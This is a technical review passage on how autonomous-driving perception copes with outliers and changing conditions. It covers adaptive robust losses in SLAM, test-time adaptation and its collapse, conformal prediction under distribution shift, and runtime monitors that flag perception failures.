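In the night images of Mahin and colleagues, YOLOv8n found 5 of the 57 buses (9 per cent), compared with 49 per cent of buses in clear weather. Faster R-CNN found 14 (25 per cent), compared with 58 per cent. YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five detectors in clear weather, found 36 per cent of people at night, down from 55 per cent. These figures include distant objects, and a lorry that fills a third of the picture should be easier to find. Still, a system that relies on such a detector would lose both street features and part of its mask at night.

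The detectors' confidence scores would not necessarily reveal the problem. Mahin and colleagues also measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that are correct. For the three YOLO models, this gap stayed below 0.03 in every condition, including night. But the measure covers only the boxes a detector outputs, so it leaves out any bus the detector misses.

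*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which an image can fall outside the training data. In a *semantic* corner case, an unfamiliar object appears in part of an otherwise ordinary image. In a *co-variate* corner case, the objects are familiar but weather, light or a sensor fault has changed the whole image. Both definitions depend on the training data, so fog stops being a corner case once the data include enough of it.

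A mask can miss objects that aren't on its list, and it can also miss a bus at night because the bus no longer looks like the ones the network learned from. Both problems can occur at once. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost & Found, a dataset of unexpected objects on roads, to test detection of unfamiliar objects and changed conditions together.

### Adapting the robust loss

A system can respond to these changes by adjusting its robust loss while it runs. Barron's family of losses makes this convenient because a single number α sets the shape. For a measurement whose residual is five times the scale c, four values of α give the following loss and weight:

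| α | Loss | Weight relative to a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (squared error) | 12.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| −2 | 1.7 | 0.02 |

Lowering α never increases the loss, so a program that only minimised the total loss over α would choose the lowest value available and give little weight to anything but a near-perfect fit. To prevent this, the program needs a penalty on low values of α.

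AEROS applies this idea to loop closures. As Ramezani and colleagues describe it, the method estimates α together with all the robot's poses by minimising

Σ (odometry residual)² + Σ [ωⱼrⱼ² + Ψ(ωⱼ, α)]

The second sum runs over the loop closures. For loop closure j, rⱼ is the residual and ωⱼ is the weight, and Ψ is a penalty that grows as the weight falls. All loop closures share one α, whereas an older method, switchable constraints, adds a separate unknown for each one.

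Ramezani and colleagues rely on Ψ to stop the optimiser from suppressing every loop closure. Ψ doesn't seem to be enough on its own, because when each weight takes its best value, the terms in the bracket add up to Barron's loss again. Ramezani and colleagues also restrict α to between −10 and 2 and assign it a variance of about 20, which probably helps prevent the suppression.

The estimate of α responds to the data. On the simulated Manhattan3500 map, it stayed near 2 without false loop closures and settled at 0 when Ramezani and colleagues added 500 false closures. The benefit of adapting α was mixed. On the CSAIL map with random false closures, the error of AEROS ranged from about 3 to 20 cm, while a fixed Geman-McClure loss stayed near 7 cm and graduated non-convexity near 1 cm. The researchers attribute the unstable error of AEROS to variation in the estimate of α.

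AEROS did best on a real lidar recording of a college quad and a garden, where the false loop closures came from places that look alike. Some of those closures were partly correct, and Ramezani and colleagues suggest that AEROS benefited from giving them partial weight instead of accepting or rejecting them outright.

### VAR-SLAM and large unknown objects

VAR-SLAM uses the same family of losses against moving objects. It extends ORB-SLAM3 with a detector that removes features on people, and leaves all other moving objects to the loss. Its penalty on low α comes from treating the residuals as draws from a probability distribution. The program picks the α that minimises

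Σ [log Z(α) + ρ(rᵢ)]

where ρ is Barron's loss and Z(α) is the constant that makes the distribution's total probability 1. A lower α makes large residuals more probable, which raises Z, so every measurement that fits well costs slightly more. With c = 1, a single residual of 5 outweighs more than 15 perfect fits in favour of α = 0 over α = 2. The program computes log Z in advance and tries every α from −10 to 2 in steps of 0.1.

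Only *local mapping*, which refines recent camera poses and map points together, uses the adaptive α. Soares and colleagues fix α at 1 when they estimate the pose of each new frame, to keep tracking fast and stable, and leave the optimisation of the whole map unchanged.

In a recording of a person moving a box, α dropped very low while the tracker followed features on the box. It rose to between 1.4 and 1.7 as the box moved away, and returned to nearly 2 once the box stood still. So the adaptation works as intended. Its effect on accuracy depends on how much of the view the object fills.

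The hardest recordings in the Bonn dataset show a large box close to the camera. The table gives the absolute trajectory error in centimetres.

| System | Moving the large box | Putting down the large box |
|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | 47.82 | 33.83 |
| NGD-SLAM | 33.99 | 23.22 |
| RSO-SLAM | 26.55 | 24.82 |
| VAR-SLAM | 25.55 | 23.43 |

NGD-SLAM masks known classes and has no method for unknown objects. VAR-SLAM's error is 25 per cent lower than NGD-SLAM's on the first recording but slightly higher on the second. RSO-SLAM uses optical flow and fixed thresholds to find unknown moving objects, and its error is within 6 per cent of VAR-SLAM's on both recordings. An error of about a quarter of a metre is still large inside one room. On all nine Bonn recordings with smaller unknown objects, VAR-SLAM's errors were below 3 cm.

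Soares and colleagues also tested the parts separately on two recordings of a person putting down a smaller box:

| Version | Box 1 (cm) | Box 3 (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | 80.67 | 16.10 |
| Adaptive loss only | 65.52 | 22.67 |
| Removal of people only | 6.92 | 4.72 |
| Both | 2.62 | 2.26 |

Soares and colleagues tested the adaptive loss with and without the detector on two market recordings. Without the detector, the loss helped only a little on one recording and made the other worse. Once the detector had removed most of the outliers, the loss reduced the errors by 15.5 and 7.6 per cent, but on the second recording it tracked 91 per cent of the route instead of 96. In the office, adding the loss to the detector raised the error from 7.5 to 9.1 cm.

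These results fit the dusk example. The parameter α determines how fast a feature's weight falls as its residual grows, but not which features have large residuals. With 60 of 100 features on the lorry, lowering α from 2 therefore leads the estimate to the lorry's motion, just as graduated non-convexity led it to the bus's. Relative to that motion, the 40 street features are a minority with large residuals, which is the pattern that a low α suits.

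### Updating the network itself

*Test-time adaptation* changes the network instead of the loss. Nobody labels the incoming images, so the method needs an objective that it can compute from the predictions alone. *Tent* (2020) uses their *entropy*,

H = −Σ p(c)·log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the network gives to class c. A prediction of 60 per cent car and 40 per cent bus has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90 and 10 per cent has 0.33. For each batch of images, Tent recalculates the mean and variance that the network uses to normalise its internal features. It also adjusts a small set of scale and shift parameters in the direction that lowers the entropy.

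Under a mild and brief shift this works well, because most predictions are still right and the update strengthens them. But it also strengthens wrong predictions. If the network classifies a bus in the rain as a car with 60 per cent probability, the update raises that probability, and the next batch starts from the altered parameters. The objective has no term to correct this. A network that classifies every object as a car with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Over a long run, the network can drift towards giving every object the same label, a failure known as *collapse*.

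Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a benchmark long enough to expose it. Each run contains 7.5 million images, equivalent to about 69 hours of video at 30 frames per second. Every image has two ImageNet-C corruptions, and one gradually gives way to another, as fog might turn to rain. The team chose severities that keep the difficulty constant for an unadapted network, so any decline over time comes from the adaptation. The table gives the same network's average accuracy, in percent, under different methods.

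| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New mean and variance for each batch | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent and CoTTA both ended far below the network that had never adapted, even though CoTTA restores a random 0.1 per cent of the parameters at every step to prevent collapse. EATA was the only earlier method of continual adaptation that stayed above the unadapted network. It avoids uncertain and repetitive images and penalises changes from the original parameters. With a vision transformer instead, EATA also fell below the unadapted network on the medium level, at 38.5 against 42.0 per cent.

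RDumb adapts much like EATA but without the penalty, and resets all parameters to their original values every 1,000 steps. This simple rule matched or beat the more elaborate methods. Recalculating the mean and variance for each batch (second row of the table) also gives a sizeable gain on its own. Errors can't accumulate because nothing is kept from one batch to the next.

### What newer studies add

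Collapse can also occur without artificial corruptions and in methods other than Tent. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports long-run decline on other kinds of shift, such as drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, and in methods that use a *teacher*, a slowly changing average of past parameters meant to stabilise learning. With RDumb, accuracy drops after every reset and recovers only as the network adapts again.

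*RDumb++* (2026) argues against the fixed schedule, under which a reset can discard useful adaptation or come after the network has collapsed. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore watch for early signs of collapse. They average the network's raw outputs over each batch and measure how strongly the result favours a few classes. When this concentration exceeds its running average, they reset part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin.

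On the hard level of Press and colleagues' benchmark, an adaptation method called ETA scored 0.3 per cent without resets, 9.8 with RDumb's fixed resets and 17.1 with Lim and colleagues' resets. When each corruption lasted for a random time, fixed resets lowered the score of another method, ROID, from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent, while Lim and colleagues' resets raised it to 21.6. But with a vision transformer, ETA scored 23.3 per cent with fixed resets and 24.5 with Lim and colleagues' resets, so much of the newer method's advantage depends on the network.

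Some papers report stable results without resets. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) allows updates in only a few directions and reports an average error of 14.15 per cent over ten rounds of CIFAR10-C, a smaller benchmark. Ten rounds on small images are weak evidence of stability over weeks of driving. All these comparisons also use image classification, and an accuracy of 17 or 24 per cent is far too low for practical use.

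There is less evidence on driving tasks. *Continual Adaptation* (2025) adapts object detectors to changing weather in SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset. One version scored 39.5 per cent, only slightly above the 39.0 per cent of an earlier method.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adapt networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. They point out that minimising entropy alone can make a network confident about the wrong scene. Their method therefore adds a check against the car's own movement:

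1. Run the network on the previous observation and take the position that it predicted for the present moment.
2. Measure the squared distance to the position that the car actually reached.
3. Propose an update that reduces both this distance and the entropy, and limit how far each parameter may move from a running average of past values.
4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with the updated network. Keep the update only if the distance has become smaller.

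The method changes about 0.11 per cent of the parameters and takes 20 milliseconds on average. Under severe corruption, it recovered on average 36.4 per cent of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30.0 per cent of the increase in collision rate. For example, if fog doubled the path error from 1 to 2 metres, a 36.4 per cent recovery would reduce it to about 1.64 metres. On a second dataset, NAVSIM, the method recovered only 9.3 per cent of the loss in an overall driving score.

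These tests can't show whether the method avoids collapse. Fang and colleagues restored the original parameters at the start of each roughly 20-second scene in the first dataset, nuScenes, and after every sample in NAVSIM. The cars also followed their recorded routes whatever the network planned, so a bad update never affected the next image.

### Can a persistent outlier become normal?

None of the studies above tests whether a model that adapts would gradually treat a long-lasting outlier as part of the scene, but the way the methods work suggests that some of them would. A lorry may stay in front of a car for ten minutes on a motorway, and dirt on the lens can last for a whole journey. Dirt also makes the car seem to stand still, as does the edge of the car's own shadow. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) cites tests in which dirt, raindrops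 and fog on cameras clearly degraded perception.

Lim and colleagues compare the current concentration of predictions with a running average, so that a street where nearly every object is a car doesn't trigger constant resets. In a simplified version of their method, the average keeps 99.5 per cent of its old value at each step. A change that lasts for 200 steps then makes up 63 per cent of the average, which would take only 20 seconds if each step were one frame at 10 frames per second. Their full method partly guards against absorbing a change this quickly by updating the average more slowly when the adapted network's predictions differ from the original network's.

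The running average of parameters in Fang and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. It keeps each proposal close to recent values, but those values can move. Fang and colleagues state that the averaging does not limit the total distance from the original network.

Depth networks would probably be the most vulnerable if they continued their usual training on video during use. In ordinary training, they can learn that a vehicle keeping pace with the camera is very far away, and a car that followed the same lorry for ten minutes would record thousands of frames that all reinforce this error. Auto-masking would exclude the lorry only while it moved at exactly the same speed as the camera.

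Periodic resets limit how long the network keeps such an error, but the network can learn the same error again if the lorry is still there. Resets also can't help if the original network was already wrong.

Treating a persistent object as normal is sometimes right, as when the box in VAR-SLAM's recording came to rest. But a parked lorry and a lorry that keeps pace with the car both produce features that agree for a long time, so a model can't tell them apart by persistence alone.

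The check by Fang and colleagues is more promising than entropy alone because it can use the car's own measured movement. Their datasets include the car's position. On the road, wheel sensors or satellite navigation could supply it independently of the images. If the car instead computes its position from the same camera, a moving lorry can shift the predicted and observed positions together, and the update will pass the check.

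## Which statistical guarantees survive a changing environment?

Test-time adaptation is meant to reduce a model's errors, but it doesn't estimate how often the adapted model will be right. *Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to construct prediction sets that contain the truth with a stated probability. It works for any model and any distribution of errors. Its one large assumption is that new cases resemble the old ones, which may no longer hold at dusk or in another city.

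### From 99 errors to a radius

The common version, *split* conformal prediction, needs labelled cases that the model has not trained on. Suppose a tracker estimates the image shift caused by the camera's motion, as in the bus example. A developer has one frame from each of 99 separate drives and knows the true shift for each. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the size of the tracker's error on each of the N = 99 frames.
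2. Choose a tolerated miss rate ε and find the k-th smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For a target of 90 per cent, ε is 0.1 and k is 90.
3. For each new frame, return every value within that distance of the tracker's estimate.

If the 90th smallest error is 1.4 pixels and the tracker estimates a shift of 10, the prediction set runs from 8.6 to 11.4.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee comes from ranking. Suppose the 99 old errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90 per cent probability of taking a rank of at most 90, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

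The guarantee from an estimation contract requires a limit on the outliers within each frame. Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't, but it requires bad frames to be as common in use as they were in calibration.

The 90 per cent coverage is an average over cases, so it can be much lower for some kinds of scene. Suppose a bus carries most of the features in 9 of the 99 frames, so the tracker follows it and is off by about 15 pixels, while its errors on the other 90 frames are all below 1.5 pixels. The 90th smallest error is then below 1.5 pixels, and the resulting sets cover about 90 per cent of all frames but none of those dominated by a bus. If a bus dominates 10 of the 99 frames instead, the 90th smallest error is about 15 pixels, and every frame gets a set about 30 pixels wide, including those without a bus.

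Coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 independent errors, the coverage from any one set varies around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a higher-ranked error as the threshold, so that the coverage from a given set meets the target with a chosen probability. For a probability of 95 per cent, their rule takes the 95th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 90th.

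### Sets of object poses

Yang and Pavone (2023) applied the idea to the pose of a known object in an image. A network predicts the positions of the object's keypoints, such as the corners of a box. Calibration then sets the size of a circle or ellipse around each predicted position so that, with the chosen probability, every region contains its true keypoint. The *pose uncertainty set* consists of every pose that would place each keypoint inside its region. Whenever all the regions contain their true keypoints, this set contains the true pose, so it does so with at least the chosen probability.

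Small regions in the image can still allow a wide range of distances. Suppose the rear of a car is 2 metres wide and 20 metres away, and spans 100 pixels. If the region around each edge is a circle of radius 5 pixels, the true span could be anything from 90 to 110 pixels, and the distance from about 18 to 22 metres.

The set has a complicated shape, so Yang and Pavone sample poses from it and average them to get a single estimate. They bound the largest possible error with semidefinite relaxations like those described earlier. On images of partly hidden objects, the sets contained the true pose as often as the theory requires. A successor, *Closure* (Gao and colleagues, 2024), measures these sets faster by sampling their boundary and fitting a ball around the samples. Sampling can miss the most distant poses, so a guaranteed bound still needs a separate calculation from outside the set.

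The guarantee depends on the calibration and test images being exchangeable. It still holds when keypoints are hidden, provided the calibration images contain similar occlusions equally often. A new lens or a darker room can break it even if every keypoint is visible.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Suppose a bus dominates 5 per cent of frames on the old route and 30 per cent on a new one. On the old route, a radius covers 90 per cent of all frames but none of those dominated by a bus, so it covers about 95 per cent of the other frames. On the new route those other frames make up only 70 per cent of the total, so coverage falls to about 66 per cent.

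Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) correct for such changes by weighting each calibration case by how much more common its input has become:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Here p_old and p_new are the probability densities of inputs before and after the change. The radius is the smallest q for which the calibration cases with errors up to q carry enough weight:

Σ wᵢ over cases with error ≤ q ≥ (1 − ε)·(Σ wᵢ + w_new)

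where w_new is the weight of the new frame. In the example, each bus frame gets weight 0.30/0.05 = 6 and each other frame 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. The bus frames now carry nearly a third of the calibration weight, so the radius rises to about 15 pixels. That restores the coverage, although a set 30 pixels wide is of little use to a car.

Reweighting also reduces the effective amount of data. If 5 of the 99 calibration frames show a bus, the weighted set is only about as informative as 43 equally weighted frames. If the new frame belongs to a kind that has become more than about 11 times as common, its weight exceeds a tenth of the total, and no finite radius satisfies the formula.

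The method assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between an image and its true answer stays the same. It also needs the density ratio, which can be difficult to estimate accurately (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*). One approach trains a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones and converts its probabilities into ratios. But if the old images were taken by day and the new ones at night, they are easy to distinguish, so a good classifier gives every old image a weight near zero. The calibration data also contain no night-time errors, and reweighting can't add them.

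*WQLCP* (Alijani and Najjaran, 2025) compares several methods on image classification, where a prediction set is a list of possible labels. The methods were calibrated on ImageNet photographs and tested on three shifted collections: newly gathered photographs (V2), drawings and other renditions (R), and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (A). The table gives percentage coverage for a 90% target and the average list length on the hardest collection.

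| Method | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Labels per set on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, ResNet-50 | 89 | 80 | 50 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Adaptive sets (APS), ViT-B | 89 | 88 | 80 | 70 | 16.4 |
| Reweighting (Tibshirani and colleagues) | 88 | 87 | 75 | 65 | 7.3 |
| WQLCP, best version | 95 | 94 | 85 | 74 | 9.5 |

A simple threshold nearly always misses the correct label on the hardest collection, and none of the four methods reaches the target there. APS does not correct for the shift, but it has higher coverage than reweighting on all three shifted collections. Its lists are more than twice as long as reweighting's on R and A, but about half as long on V2. With ResNet-50 instead of ViT-B, APS covers only 20 per cent on the hardest collection, so the choice of network can matter as much as the correction.

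WQLCP replaces the density ratio with a heuristic based on how badly another network reconstructs each image. It weights each calibration image by its reconstruction error divided by the test image's error. But in the published formula, the test image's error appears in every weight and cancels out, so the weights depend only on the calibration images. Any response to the shift has to come from a separate step that rescales the scores. Even this method's 74 per cent coverage was uneven. About an eighth of the images in the hardest collection were especially hard to reconstruct, and coverage on those was 42 per cent.

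### Bounds from the size of the shift

A developer who can't estimate the ratio may still be able to put an upper bound on how much the conditions have changed. *Total variation distance*, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Feldman and colleagues use it in a system that learns which states of a robot are unsafe. People watch simulated flights and stop any that go wrong. The program stores the state at which each stopped flight ended and marks a region around those states, calibrated to contain a chosen share of future errors. If d is the distance between the old and new distributions of error states, their bound is

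coverage ≥ 1 − ε − (N/(N + 1))·(2d − d²)

The paper prints this inequality in reverse but then uses it as an upper limit on misses, which requires the direction shown here. For ε = 0.1, d = 0.05 and many calibration points, the allowed miss rate is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.0025, or 19.75 per cent.

The term 2d − d² comes from swapping the new case with a calibration case. Draws from the two distributions can be paired so that they are equal with probability 1 − d. A swap involves two such pairs, so it leaves the data unchanged with probability (1 − d)² and changes them with probability 1 − (1 − d)² = 2d − d².

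A simpler argument gives a tighter limit when the calibration cases are independent of the new one. The prediction set or region is fixed after calibration, and the probability that a new case falls outside it differs between the two distributions by at most d. The miss rate is therefore at most ε + d, which is 15 per cent for ε = 0.10 and d = 0.05. Aolaritei and colleagues' formula gives the same figure as a special case.

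| Distance d | Misses allowed by the swapping bound (%) | Misses allowed by the direct bound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19.75 | 15 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 53.75 | 35 |

The last row applies to the two routes if frames with a bus look the same on both, and so do frames without one. The actual miss rate there is about 34 per cent, just below the direct bound.

Estimating d between two sets of camera images is impractical because images vary in too many ways. Comparing the distributions of the errors, which are single numbers, is enough, but it requires true values from the new conditions. A developer who had enough of those values could recalibrate instead.

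The miss rate can stay low even after a large shift. Feldman and colleagues simulated a quadcopter that sometimes hits pillars in either half of a room. They used 25 errors to calibrate for a 5 per cent miss rate, then changed how often flights started in each half. The miss rate stayed near 5 per cent at every mixture when the calibration data included errors from both halves. But when the data came from only one half, the miss rate rose sharply as flights from the other half became more common.

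This differs from the bus example because the quadcopter's region covered both kinds of error well, so changing the mixture had little effect. A developer can aim for the same property by calibrating separately for day and night, or for streets with and without heavy traffic. At a 90 per cent target, each group needs at least 9 calibration cases. The system also has to recognise which group a new case belongs to, but a tracker that has locked on to a bus may not detect that a bus is present.

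### Widening the sets for a stated class of shifts

Aolaritei and colleagues first specify the shifts under which the guarantee should hold. Their *Lévy-Prokhorov* sets allow every error to change by up to λ, which covers a slight blur that adds at most half a pixel to each error. In addition, a fraction ρ of cases may change without limit, as when a bus fills the view in some frames.

Let F(q) be the share of old errors that are at most q. The lowest coverage that a radius q can have under any such shift is

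F(q − λ) − ρ

To keep coverage at 1 − ε, the developer therefore takes the quantile of the old errors at level 1 − ε + ρ and adds λ. For a 90 per cent target with ρ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5 pixels, the result is the 95 per cent quantile plus half a pixel. With only 99 calibration errors, a small correction changes the result to the 96th smallest error plus half a pixel.

No finite radius works once ρ reaches ε, so at a 90 per cent target the method can tolerate arbitrary errors in fewer than one additional frame in ten. This limit resembles a breakdown point, but for frames instead of features. The new route exceeds it because features on a bus are in the majority in an additional 25 per cent of its frames. The developer could instead set λ to 15 pixels, since the bus adds at most about 15 pixels to any error, but the radius would again be too large to be useful.

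The parameters λ and ρ can describe changes in the images or in the errors. Converting a limit on image changes into a limit on errors requires a bound on how much the model's output can change with its input, and for a neural network that bound can be very loose. Aolaritei and colleagues mostly work with the errors directly, so the developer has to decide how much worse the errors could get.

### A test among moving vehicles

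In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the shift while a car is driving. In their simulation, the car shares a two-lane corridor with two other vehicles, one approaching in the car's own lane. A predictor forecasts the other vehicles' paths, and the car plans a route that avoids a prediction set around each forecast. In ten test environments, the other vehicles' goals are moved sideways by increasing amounts.

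The car first watches the vehicles briefly and computes their average sideways speed. A generative model, trained on five of the ten environments, produces artificial forecast errors for that speed, and these serve as calibration data. The planner then adds a margin for the difference between artificial and real errors. The team compared four versions with a coverage target of 90 per cent:

| Version | Calibration errors | Added margin | Result |
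|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | from one fixed environment | none | frequent safety violations when the car planned only once |
| 1 | artificial, for the observed speed | none | some violations when the car planned only once |
| 2 | artificial, for the observed speed | estimated from test data | target met in all ten environments, almost no violations |
| 3 | artificial, for the observed speed | from a theoretical bound | same as version 2 |

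Version 1 shows that calibration data resembling the new conditions are not enough without a margin. Replanning at every step reduced collisions in the first two versions, even where their prediction sets missed the coverage target. Coverage and safety are therefore separate measurements. For example, a forecast can miss by a metre on the side away from the car without causing harm.

The guarantee requires the margin to be at least as large as the real difference. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that difference from a few runs in the new environment or, if there are none, from the most similar environments they have seen. The five unseen environments all lay between or next to the ones used for training, and a single observable number described the whole shift. Fog that hides distant walls, dazzles the camera and slows the traffic would be much harder to summarise in one number. The simulated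 car was also given the positions of the other vehicles, so the test covers forecasting but not perception.

Speed is another obstacle. Planning takes about 42 milliseconds per step, but generating 500 to 1,000 artificial errors raises the total to as much as half a second, which is longer than the simulation's time step of an eighth of a second.

### Adjusting the radius during use

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't need a description of the shift. It keeps a working miss rate εₜ and updates it after every frame:

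εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ·(ε − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the set and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which enlarges the next set, and each success raises it by 0.001. The set contains every possible value if the working rate falls too low, and is empty if the rate rises too high.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T frames, the total change in the working rate is γ times the sum of all the differences ε − missₜ. The working rate can't go below −γ or above 1 + γ, because sets that contain everything never miss and empty sets always do. Therefore

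|average miss rate − ε| ≤ (max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of data, including one that an opponent chooses. With a starting value of ε₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 91/T. At 10 frames per second, the average may therefore differ from the target by up to 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 frames (100 seconds) and by up to 0.91 percentage points after 10,000 frames (about 17 minutes).

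A limit on the average miss rate doesn't prevent many misses in a row. Suppose a car uses the 99 calibration errors from before and spends 45 seconds on an easy road without a miss. The working rate climbs from 0.1 to 0.55, and the radius shrinks to the 45th smallest error. The car then enters a fog bank where every error is larger than all 99 calibration errors. It takes 61 misses in a row for the set to expand to include everything. At 15 metres per second, the car travels about 90 metres in that time, yet the average miss rate over the whole drive is 12 per cent.

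If the fog continues, the method returns a set containing every possible value for nine frames, then a finite set that misses the true value on the tenth, and repeats. It meets the 90 per cent target but gives the car no useful information. Adding recent errors to the calibration data would help, since the finite sets could then grow to fit the errors made in fog.

Each update also needs the true value soon after the prediction. If the system forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, the car can observe the pedestrian's actual position two seconds later. But when the system estimates something about the present, such as the distance to a lorry or the motion of the camera, later frames don't reveal the true value, so it needs another sensor. As with the check by Fang and colleagues, the same camera can't reliably supply both the estimate and the true value.

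### Errors that last for many frames

Structured outliers usually affect more than one frame. A lorry beside the car can corrupt hundreds of consecutive estimates in the same way, so frames from one drive are not independent samples. At 10 frames per second, ninety-nine consecutive frames cover about ten seconds and may show one lorry or none. Shuffling them doesn't help, because none of them shows the lorry in a future drive.

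A frame-level target also does not specify how the misses are distributed. A system with 90 per cent coverage could miss one frame in ten on every drive, or every frame on one drive in ten. The second pattern is far more dangerous for a car that can tolerate a single bad frame.

The remedy is to calibrate on whole drives. Each drive's score is its largest error. With 99 calibration drives, the 90th smallest score gives a radius that covers every frame of a new drive with 90 per cent probability. This holds however the errors within a drive depend on one another, as long as the drives are exchangeable. Rahaman and colleagues score each run by its largest scaled forecast error over all times and vehicles. Cherenson and Panagou use one score per mission for each type of robot in a team, and can allow a set number of robots to fail. For example, they might require at least four of five robots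 tracking a target to stay within their error limits throughout the mission.

This takes 99 labelled drives instead of 99 frames, and the radius has to cover the largest error in a typical drive. If a lorry dominates the view at some point on more than a tenth of drives, the radius has to be large enough to cover the error the lorry causes.

### Shifts that the system causes itself

Planning with a prediction set can also change the behaviour the set describes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car and a pedestrian. The car calibrates its forecasts while driving cautiously, and pedestrians stay close to their predicted paths. It therefore shrinks its safety margin and drives faster. But pedestrians react differently to a faster car, so the forecast errors from calibration are no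 longer exchangeable with the new ones.

Their method changes the car's plan in stages. It begins with a margin known to be safe, records how pedestrians respond, and finds the radius q that suits the current plan. Before switching to a new plan, it widens the radius to

q + β·(largest change in the car's control commands)

where β limits how far a pedestrian's path can move for each unit of change in those commands. Suppose q is 1.2 metres and β times the change is 0.3 metres. The new plan then has to keep a margin of 1.5 metres until new recordings justify a smaller one.

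The guarantee depends on β, and therefore on the assumption that small changes in driving cause proportionately small changes in walking. This assumption may not hold for a pedestrian deciding whether to cross. If the car approaches slightly faster, the pedestrian can step back instead of forward, and the two possible paths are soon metres apart.

These guarantees also require a lot of data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' formula requires at least 150 recorded runs for every change of plan to guarantee 90 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence. Cherenson and Panagou address the same feedback in robot teams, where wider margins change the robots' movements and therefore their errors. Their rule for choosing the rank gives the same confidence with as few as 29 missions, but must then use the largest error.

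Feldman and colleagues show what can happen without a correction for this feedback. Their quadcopter's original controller hit an obstacle in 52 per cent of flights. They marked a region calibrated to contain 90 per cent of that controller's errors, then modified the controller to avoid the region. The new controller still crashed in 32 per cent of 50 test flights. The crashes had moved to the corners of the obstacles. The region was a valid summary of the old controller's errors, but because the new controller avoided it, all the new errors fell outside it.

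Another version kept the original controller until its planned path entered the region, then steered towards a recorded safe flight. Its behaviour therefore changed only after the warning, and crashes fell to 14 per cent. Missed warnings should cause crashes in at most about 5 per cent of flights on average. The calibration does not guarantee safety after the switch, when the backup controller can make its own errors.

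## Can deployed systems tell when their perception has failed?

A backup controller or a human driver can take over only if an alarm comes in time. Developers therefore add *runtime monitors*, programs that check perception's output during use, when the true answer is unknown. A monitor's *detection rate* is the share of failures that set it off, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of correctly perceived frames that set it off. Making a monitor more sensitive raises both rates.

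Because failures are rare, a false-alarm rate that looks low can make a monitor useless. Suppose perception fails in 100 of 100,000 frames, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of the failures but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other frames. It catches 95 failures and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are real. At 10 frames per second, a driver would get a false alarm about every two seconds. Waiting for ten suspicious frames in a row would remove most isolated false alarms, but it would take about a second, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres.

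### Checking the fit

The check that needs the least extra computation uses the residuals that the estimator has already computed. It raises an alarm if the accepted measurements fit badly or if too few measurements fit at all, so it can miss a failure when the wrong measurements agree with one another. The table again uses the example of the camera with 100 features and one pixel of noise, where the street shifts by 10 pixels and the bus by 25. The estimator picks the largest group of features within 2 pixels of a common value.

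| Features | Largest group | Second-largest group | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 street, 30 bus | 67 | 29 | right |
| 40 street, 60 scattered | 39 | about 5 | right |
| 40 street, 60 bus | 57 | 38 | wrong |
| 10 street, 90 bus | 86 | 10 | wrong |

The typical residual in the largest group is about 0.9 pixels in every row, so no residual threshold separates the correct estimates from the wrong ones. Requiring the largest group to contain at least half of the features rejects the correct estimate in the second row and accepts both wrong ones.

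The size of the second-largest group is more informative. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever that group was more than half as large as the largest would detect the failure in the third row without a false alarm in the first two. It would still miss the failure in the last row, where the bus has nearly all the features.

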